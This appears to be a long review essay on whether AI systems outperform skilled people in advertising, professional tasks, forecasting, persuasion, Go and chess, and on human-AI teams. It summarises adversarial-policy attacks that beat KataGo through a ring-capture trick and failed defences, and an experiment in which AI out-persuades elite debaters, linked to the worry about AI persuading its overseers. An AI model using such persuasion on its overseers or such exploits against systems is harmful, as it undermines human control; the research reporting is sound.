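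In advertising, researchers can judge whose work is better by counting what customers do, without relying on an expert. Business professors at New York University and Emory University compared advertisements for beauty products made by human experts, made by AI, and made by people and then edited by AI. Kahn reports that in an online trial, the advertisements made entirely by AI drew 19% more clicks. Those edited by AI did worse than those people made alone.

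When viewers learned that AI had made an advertisement, they were almost a third less likely to buy the product. If this effect and the AI advertisements' advantage simply multiply, an AI advertisement would bring in 119 sales for every 100 from a human one when nobody knew its origin, and about 80 when everyone did. Much professional work has to please someone, so a customer's dislike of AI matters in a way it doesn't in chess, where a win counts the same whoever makes the moves. The study is evidence that AI can outperform the average expert in the trial, but not that it can outperform the most gifted advertising people, whose campaigns are rare and hard to reproduce in an experiment.

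### A self-contained task and a whole job

Only the accounting study reports how AI did against the best individual who took part.

| Study | Human side | Best AI result | Did AI beat the best person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One experienced professional per task | 74% wins or ties, February 2026 | Not shown |
| Remote Labor Index | One paid freelancer per project | 15.8% wins or ties, July 2026 | No, it lost most projects |
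| MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians | 83.2% against 36.1% | Not tested against specialists |
| Month-end close | 12 junior accountants | 100% against an average of about 37% | Yes, by about ten points |
| Legal research | Lawyers with search tools | 78% against a median of 69% | Not shown |
| Beauty advertisements | Human experts | 19% more clicks | Not shown |

In every one of these studies, somebody had already done part of the professional's job before the AI started by deciding what the work was, collecting what was needed and settling what a good result would be. OpenAI tested how much this matters by cutting its GDPval requests to 42% of their original length. The shorter versions left out where to find particular data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

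Another Mercor benchmark, APEX-Agents, gives similar evidence. Its tasks are for investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, and the relevant documents are in a folder with duplicates, half-finished work and files about other clients. According to Brand and Burnham, the best score in February 2026 was 30%, although the tasks take a person only about two hours. The scoring differs from GDPval's, and Mercor chose tasks that models found hard, so the disorganized files are only part of the reason for the low score.

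The studies also leave out whole kinds of work. GDPval has no tasks that depend on confidential personal data, a firm's own software, long familiarity with a business, or conversation. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring, because it involves the client, and project management, because it involves a team. GDPval included occupations in which at least 60% of tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital, so up to 40% of the work in some of them may happen away from a computer.

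The digital part of a job often depends on conversation and familiarity. An accountant might change the allowance for unpaid bills after someone in the sales department mentions that a customer is about to go bankrupt. Chris Kercher, a litigator, told Kahn that Claude writes better than most of his junior lawyers, but he still relies on experience to predict whether an argument will work in front of a particular judge, which a test could assess only by including that judge.

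## Are skilled humans already near the limit in forecasting and persuasion?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025) that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Brundage and colleagues had seen no principled reason why the best human performance should be the best possible, but Narayanan and Kapoor proposed one for tasks whose outcomes are partly random.

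### The argument from irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they have made testable predictions. They argue that chess rewards fast, long calculation, so programs are now so strong that a person paired with one can hardly do better than play its moves. Most real work doesn't need such speed. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build automated tools for the fast part and keep control of the whole. They therefore expect few real-world mental tasks on which AI will outperform people by as much as it does in chess.

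Their other reason is irreducible error, the error that even a perfect performer would make because outcomes are partly random. If skilled people make hardly any mistakes beyond that, a better system can improve on them very little. Narayanan and Kapoor think skilled people are already this close to the limit in forecasting and persuasion. They compare AI with trained people, preferably ones who work in teams and use simple automated tools. They admit that people have minor weaknesses, such as limited patience and poor calibration (saying 90% about events that happen 80% of the time), and that it isn't clear how much to allow for these.

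Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they think people can stop it from gaining dangerous power. Doing so is much easier if no AI system can persuade its overseers to act against their own interests.

### What a perfect forecaster would score

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if the event happens, and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't.

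Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 and expects to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, which is 0.21. Someone who says 0.6 expects 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36, which is 0.22. In general, if the true chance is q and the forecast is p:

expected score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

A forecast's expected Brier score is the sum of an irreducible error and the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. Only the gap depends on the forecaster, and squaring it means that small mistakes add little to the score. Being ten points out adds 0.01, and being two points out adds 0.0004. If the true probability is 0.7 and a person forecasts 0.6, an AI system that corrected the forecast to exactly 0.7 would improve the expected score by less than 5%.

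Luck can easily hide an improvement of that size. In the 30% of cases where the event doesn't happen, the person who said 0.6 gets the better score. Over 50 independent questions like this one, the worse forecaster would finish ahead of the perfect one about 22% of the time. The perfect forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error after about 340 questions.

The limit in draughts is known. Perfect play leads to a draw, so a player who never loses has reached it. In forecasting, nobody can look up the true chance that a government will fall before March. A long record of forecasts can show that one forecaster is better than another, but not that the better one has reached the limit.

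The irreducible error also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that half of the events that look 70% likely from the national news are really 90% likely and the other half 50%, and that a reader of the local newspapers can tell which is which. That reader expects a score of 0.17 (the average of 0.09 and 0.25) instead of 0.21. So skilled people are near the limit only if more reading would hardly help them, and reading a great deal quickly is one of the clearest advantages of AI.

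### ForecastBench and the 2024 superforecasters

Superforecasters are people who have excelled in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Regular forecasters were therefore far from the limit, and only the best forecasters could already be near it.

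ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model in their sample, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. They noted that the statistician Nate Silver had expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen had expected it to need one or two.

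By July 2026 several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards what is irrelevant or out of date, and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then weighs their reasoning and gives the final probability. The institute calculated a p-value of 0.41 for this system, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

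The institute separates dataset questions from market questions. It generates dataset questions automatically from records such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflicts. AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May, helped by their ability to look up large amounts of data and work out how often something has happened before. Market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chance of an event, and more often concern one-off situations. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on these, the first AI system to do so.

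The human data in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. It estimates how they would do on newer questions by statistical extrapolation, which it says becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human predictions in the autumn of 2026. The institute interprets its results as parity because the margins of error overlap too much to show that AI is ahead.

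Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, raised further objections. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (spring 2026) gave Brier scores on market questions of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been exactly right, that gap would mean the system's were typically off by about 14 percentage points. The gap had closed by July, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that some market questions are really dataset questions. For example, whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record can largely be answered by consulting climate data.

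Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them in an earlier analysis, and a system can score well by repeating accurate market prices. Nobody has established whether the leading systems do this. Both objections are particularly relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerned geopolitical events, not temperatures or share prices.

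### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

The forecasting platform Metaculus holds a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, with hundreds of entrants. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won it for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, Hindustan Times reports. People had taken the top two places in the spring contest.

A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, as Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) acknowledges. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is likely to be both good and lucky, so a single win is weak evidence of which leading forecaster is best. Three AI systems finishing in the top five is better evidence of skill than one win, though they may have had the same luck if they relied on similar models.

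Some of the developers have also made money from their forecasts. FutureSearch, whose system came fifth, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, although Preseen's system didn't reach the Cup's top five. Bettors choose questions where they think the price is wrong, so their profits show an advantage over other bettors on those questions, which is different from beating the best forecasters on a list someone else has chosen. The Preseen developer's return is also an extreme case among a great many accounts, most of which nobody writes about.

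### FutureEval and the ten professionals

FutureEval, also organised by Metaculus, compares AI systems directly with people on new questions. Ten professional forecasters with excellent records answer some of the questions that Metaculus sets for AI forecasting programs, or bots. Metaculus picks a team of the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared ones. It then combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

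The score for a question depends on the probability that each team gave to what actually happened:

bot team's score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

The score is zero if the teams are equally accurate and negative if the professionals are more accurate. The last column of the table converts each season's average into the probability the bots would have given to the actual outcome if the professionals had given it 70%.

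| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability when professionals say 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest figures. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, but with a p-value of 0.935, this is no evidence that they were really better. Still, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the bot team did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weaker bots made the combined forecast worse.

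In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Bots had nearly matched them by the summer of 2026, so that projection now looks cautious, unless progress stops at the professionals' level.

### How these results fit together

The leading human forecasters and AI systems are now close enough for luck to decide their order, so an AI system can win the Cup in the same summer that four professionals beat every bot in another contest. The human competition also differs between contests, since the Cup is open to anyone, FutureEval uses ten selected professionals, and ForecastBench uses an estimate of how the superforecasters of 2024 would do today.

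These comparisons also differ in how they choose the AI forecasters. The Cup's winner and the top system on ForecastBench are each picked as the best of a large field after the results are in, which favours lucky systems. Metaculus chooses its bot team using separate questions, so the team's score is a fairer estimate of how good the bots are.

Four professionals beat every bot, yet the two teams were almost equal. One likely reason is that combining forecasts helped the bots more. In the spring season, the professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so each could draw on the group's knowledge before Metaculus took the median. The bots worked separately, and a median can remove mistakes that only a few of them make.

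The high p-value doesn't prove that the teams are equal, either. In the spring, on 99 shared questions, the margin of error on the average score was about 3.6 points, so the professionals could have been almost five points better or the bots more than two points better. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 1,300 questions with the same variation.

The main question for Narayanan and Kapoor is whether the bots will level off near the professionals' level. The bots' score should rise to about zero and stay there if skilled people are at the limit, but become clearly positive if people are well short of it. In either case, the score should be close to zero when the bots catch up, so the summer result can't distinguish the two. The gain of about one point between spring and summer was also well within what chance could produce (p = 0.784).

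There are signs that forecasting can still improve. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter article by a skilled forecaster who works with Preseen, attributes the bots' progress to how much research they can do. In half an hour, a bot can do work that would take its author a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question, and followed Vatican newsletters for another to learn the Pope's travel plans. According to the article, people often rely on judgement because the full analysis would take too long, a shortcut that bots don't need. The bots also have faults that developers could fix, such as failing to open some web pages. If they match professionals despite those faults, the limit is probably beyond both.

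AI systems can also practise forecasting on past events, which people can't do once they know the outcomes. A developer can give a system only the information available before an event, ask for a forecast, then change the instructions and try again on the same question. This works only if the old data contain no hints of the outcome, and the results are noisy because a good forecast sometimes gets a bad score.

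Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. He regards conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock-market crash, as an open test. Such forecasts are often what decision-makers need, but they are hard to score because only one party wins and nobody sees what would have happened if the other had won.

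As of December 2026, the prediction about forecasting has held, since AI has no established lead over trained people in general and there is even less evidence of a lead on geopolitical questions alone. The argument behind the prediction looks weaker, because AI went from far behind professional forecasters to level with them in about a year, and nothing yet shows that their level is the limit.

### Four experiments on persuasion

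The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which prevents them from choosing the analysis with the most striking result.

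In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion as the change in agreement compared with the change among people who had chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

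The human persuaders included random laypeople, who were ordinary online workers, and tournament winners, who were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 online workers in a four-round contest. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising company, and the typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters helped choose the proposals, were paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000.

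| Human persuaders | Number | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Unlike most studies of professionals, this study also compares AI with the best individual. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for AI. They adjusted each person's estimate towards the group average because nobody held enough conversations to be measured precisely. Without that adjustment, three people's estimates were significantly above AI's, but chance would have produced about 16 such results if everyone had been exactly as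 persuasive as AI.

Forty-three debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, see its instructions, check how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's opinion, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they used about 54% more checkable factual claims but were only 1.0 point more persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

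The table makes coaching look less effective than the direct comparison does, because it measures most groups against AI's average over three experiments. The debaters trailed the AI systems in their own experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after. Only about half of that narrowing came from the debaters, since AI also did slightly worse in the second experiment.

### Why the AI systems won

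The AI systems wrote replies averaging 294 words and started them in less than a second. The debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To see how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems write replies about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. The estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

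The AI systems were probably more persuasive because they gave more information. An unrestricted system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much opinions changed. The number of accurate claims predicted opinion change less well, and participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false. So the systems' advantage didn't depend on better evidence, though some of them were more accurate than the human persuaders.

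Speed seems to explain the AI systems' advantage here, though Narayanan and Kapoor held that it gives machines little advantage outside tasks like chess. At the same speed and length, the systems were no better than the best group of people. This helps Narayanan and Kapoor's case, since it would occur if skilled people already write nearly the most persuasive 54 words. But it would also occur if the systems and the debaters had merely reached about the same level. A real campaign would have no reason to slow its AI down, so the unrestricted comparison is more relevant to what AI can do.

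People may also have been slower than necessary. The experimenters disabled copying and pasting to stop people from submitting AI-written text, which also kept canvassers from using prepared paragraphs. Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind trained people with simple automated tools, and a stock of good paragraphs would count as such a tool. Whether it would close a gap of four or five points is unknown.

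### Changing an opinion and acting against one's interest

In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The persuaders were an AI system and 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, participants gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser, making the AI more than three times as effective.

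Giving away a pound costs something, but it is a weak test of persuasion against self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which asked people to give up a £20 bonus. People often give to charity willingly and may be acting on values they already hold. Persuading them to do so is different from persuading an engineer to disable a safety system or a pensioner to hand over her savings.

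The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI still led by 1.5 points. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A brief effect could still matter if someone has to vote or send money the same day, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would make it last.

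The experiments used only text conversations between strangers, with paid participants. A colleague's request or a doctor's advice can work partly because the listener already trusts the person, and long messages may help less in spoken conversation. Salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also be more persuasive than debaters.

The evidence is still strong enough to reject the general claim that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in text. World-class debaters, with preparation, prizes and coaching, changed opinions much less than AI systems did in the same kind of conversation. The narrower prediction about self-interest remains untested and is hard to test ethically, because researchers can't try to persuade volunteers to give up their savings. The clearest evidence may therefore come from records of fraud.

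## Can people still beat such a system, or add to it?

A system that outperforms the best people on average may still have weaknesses that someone can exploit. A person who would lose to it may still improve its work by correcting its mistakes. Researchers have tested both possibilities most thoroughly in games.

### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. By 2022 it was much better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to beat it. The attacker played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could look up which move KataGo's neural network would choose in any position, but it had no access to the network's internal numbers. Its training took about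 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

Programmers measure KataGo's search before each move in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much better than the best professionals, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. When KataGo used ten million visits, which take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

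The same attacker loses to ordinary amateurs, because it beats KataGo with a trick. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lures KataGo into surrounding some of the attacker's stones with a connected ring, then closes in on the ring from outside. A person would notice the danger and save the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the stones.

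Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied records of the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without a computer. Playing online, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team did not run. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat any opponent, human or machine. He beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, against which the attacker had won only 6.1% of games. The attacker still chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, while Pelrine could adapt the idea to a new opponent.

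People can beat a superhuman program, but they did so by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. Go players had practised against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before then.

These results also contradict the assumption behind Elo ratings that players can be ranked on one scale. Under the Elo formula, a 97.3% score would place the attacker about 620 points above KataGo. Amateurs beat the attacker, so they would rank higher still, yet KataGo beats professionals who beat those amateurs. Ratings predict results well against opponents who play in the usual way, but poorly against someone who has prepared for a particular program.

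### Attempts to repair the program

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its training games from positions with a threatened ring. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer win, losing all 50 games in one test even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different version of the trick to win 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

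In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They wanted a program that never makes a losing mistake a person would avoid, and that nobody can beat using only a little computing power.

- The first defence was Wu's, which he had continued and extended. KataGo's versions of late 2023 and May 2024 had each had more than twice as much of this training as the one from May 2023.
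- The second was an arms race. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds.
- The third was a different kind of neural network. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program on a transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly.

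Each time, they trained new attackers against the defended program.

| Defended program | Attacker's win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, late 2023 | 91%, with a new trick | 512 |
| KataGo, late 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 81% | 512 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 42%, with a different attacker | 65,536 |
| Transformer program | 78% | 65,536 |

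KataGo is superhuman even at 512 visits. In the new trick in the first row, KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stopped it from taking a stone back. This trick did not involve a ring.

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But KataGo did not learn the general idea that a ring can be captured, which a beginner can grasp from one explanation. After the transformer failed too, the researchers suspected that self-play itself was to blame. A program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely encounter the positions it misjudges, because neither copy tries to create them.

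A system can therefore be the best in the world on average and still fail badly in particular positions. How much this matters depends on whether those positions come up. Two professionals playing normally seldom create such a ring, so KataGo remains an excellent teacher. Patients don't try to mislead a program that reads X-rays. But many people would profit from finding the blind spots of a program that checks tax returns, and its accuracy on last year's returns would be a poor guide to its accuracy once they had found some.

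### Chess teams of people and computers

In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov tried a new form of chess in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a computer during the game. His match against Veselin Topalov ended 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers a month earlier. The computers may have narrowed the gap by catching blunders, which helps the player who makes more of them, but six games are a small sample.

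Freestyle chess tournaments, which began in 2004 and 2005, allowed any combination of people, programs and machines, and players called the mixed teams centaurs. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1398, won the first big event. Using four chess programs on three ordinary computers, they beat a team led by a grandmaster 2.5–1.5 in the final. Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent could expect to score about 0.3 points in a hundred games. The amateurs were skilled at running the programs and deciding which of them to trust.

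In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, later compared 850 performances from the freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 with about as many by programs playing alone in the same years. He judged every move with a stronger program from 2013. The teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched that program's choices. But when he ranked performances by average error size, the teams did slightly worse than the programs alone. So the advantage of adding a person was already small or uncertain, depending on the measure.

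The human contribution soon became smaller. Chow (2010), in *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, remarked that advanced chess had not really taken off because "the amount that the human can contribute keeps shrinking". The best later evidence comes from a tournament with 30 entrants, which Nickel (2014) described in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* after 18 of its 29 rounds. The centaurs (people playing with the help of programs) had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13 of their 96 games against programs running alone, a score of 53.5 to 42.5. That is a lead of about 40 Elo points, but it is a little under two standard errors from an even score, so luck could explain it. The centaurs had also played White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored about 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal numbers of each their lead would have been nearer 30 points.

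Nickel, who directed the tournament, says a person could still help by comparing several programs, spending more time on critical positions and choosing between moves that the programs rated equally. One game in the tournament shows how hard it was to know which program to trust. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a queen check that would have won, but his programs rated the position as a draw, so he exchanged pieces into an equal endgame. His opponent had meanwhile noticed that another program, Komodo, was considering the check. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find it, while Houdini, a rival program, took 80 minutes even to suggest it.

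Intagrand, a human-led team, won the 2014 Freestyle Battle chess tournament with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). At a similar tournament in 2017, a program running alone finished first and the best centaur (a human and computer playing together) came third.

Wins have become rare in top-level correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use computers. The Washington Times (2016) reported that 87% of the games in the final of the 28th world championship were draws. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that strong events now regularly end without a single win. He took the title with two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. As late as 2017, he had beaten the Russian champion with a prepared move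 that programs did not at first evaluate as strong. He says such discoveries are now rare because newer programs evaluate positions with neural networks.

Draws are weaker evidence than they seem that people have nothing to add. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two nearly perfect players will draw even if a person helps one of them. People may be able to contribute for longer in work that has no such limit. In chess, programs passed the highest human rating in about 2006. Centaurs, teams of people and programs, were at best narrowly ahead of programs alone in 2014 and behind them in 2017. This suggests that people could still add something for roughly a decade after they could no longer win on their own.

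### What experiments on human-AI pairs find

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people working alone, an AI system working alone, and the two working together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper puts their results on a common scale, g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

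The pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, person or machine, was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). If results follow a bell curve, the average pair scored at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results. An employer who cared only about measured performance would have done better, on average, to use the better performer alone.

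The average hides a large difference:

| Who was better alone | Pair compared with the better one (g) |
|---|---|
| The person | +0.46 |
| The AI system | −0.54 |

In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's suggestion and made the final decision. One team ran the same experiment with different tasks. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing, the AI 73%, and the pair only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who are poor at it don't. This hypothesis fits both tasks.

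The comparison is slightly unfair to the pairs, because Vaccaro and colleagues picked the better single performer after seeing the results. If a person and an AI system were equally good, luck would put one of them ahead, and the pair would be compared with that lucky score. This bias is small when one side is much stronger, as with the hotel reviews, so it can't explain the whole pattern.

Most of these experiments used older AI that classified images or text. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the results included the AI's performance alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and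 the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. But the findings match those of the earlier analysis, even though the two collections hardly overlap.

The newer data also suggest that pairs do better when the person and the AI handle different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 data had planned such a division in advance, too few for a firm conclusion. The association is stronger in the 2026 data, but studies that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

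### When overriding the machine helps

Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases and a reviewer makes the final decision. If she corrects five of its ten errors but overturns eight of its 90 right answers, the pair is right in 90 + 5 − 8 = 87 cases, three fewer than the system alone.

If a is the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its errors that she corrects and b the share of its right answers that she spoils, then:

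pair's accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

She helps only if she corrects more cases than she spoils. That requires (1 − a)c to be larger than ab, which is the same as:

c / b > a / (1 − a)

To improve on an AI that is right 90% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. In the example she corrects 50% of wrong answers and spoils about 9% of right ones, so she is only about 5.6 times as likely.

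The requirement becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. The same reviewer, with the same habits, would raise the accuracy of a system that is right 73% of the time to 80%, but lower that of a system that is right 99% of the time to 91%. She still catches half of the second system's errors, but to improve its accuracy she would have to spoil fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers. This may partly explain why centaurs lost their advantage in chess, since better programs left them fewer errors to correct and just as many good moves to spoil.

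The reviewer can improve on the AI's results without being better than it overall. If she overrode it in only five cases and was right in four of them, the pair would score 93. She could do this if she knew something the system did not, like the accountant who has heard that a customer is about to go bankrupt. Her overrides help only if she is usually right when the two disagree, and she can check this by recording every override and how it turned out. A record of only the errors she caught would mislead her, because it would leave out the correct answers she changed to wrong ones.

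### Doctors working with a language model

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work through written cases with their usual reference sources alone or with GPT-4 as well. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

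The doctors had access to a system that diagnosed better than they did, yet gained almost nothing from it. They may have used it like a search engine, asking narrow questions, while the researchers gave it the whole case and a carefully written prompt. The doctors may also have kept their first opinion when the system's answer differed. The result concerns written cases, which already contained everything relevant, whereas a doctor at a bedside can notice things nobody has written down.

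In a second trial, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues tested decisions about treatment and further care, which often have no single right answer. Among 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. The doctors using GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so they gained from the model without measurably improving on it. The margin of error on that comparison was about eight points either way, so the doctors could have made the results modestly better or worse.

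Both trials used a model that is now old. MAI-DxO's lead over generalists suggests that a newer model would make fewer errors for a doctor to catch, which would make the override condition harder to meet.

### What people can learn from stronger systems

Pelrine got the idea for beating KataGo from another program's games. Professionals have also learned from Go programs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of accounts of AI systems' unexpected solutions, credits AlphaGo's surprising 37th move against Lee Sedol with opening up strategies that Go players had long avoided.

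Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analyzed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of the moves improved markedly after AlphaGo's victories. Players also departed more often from earlier professionals' sequences, and their new moves were better than new moves had been before.

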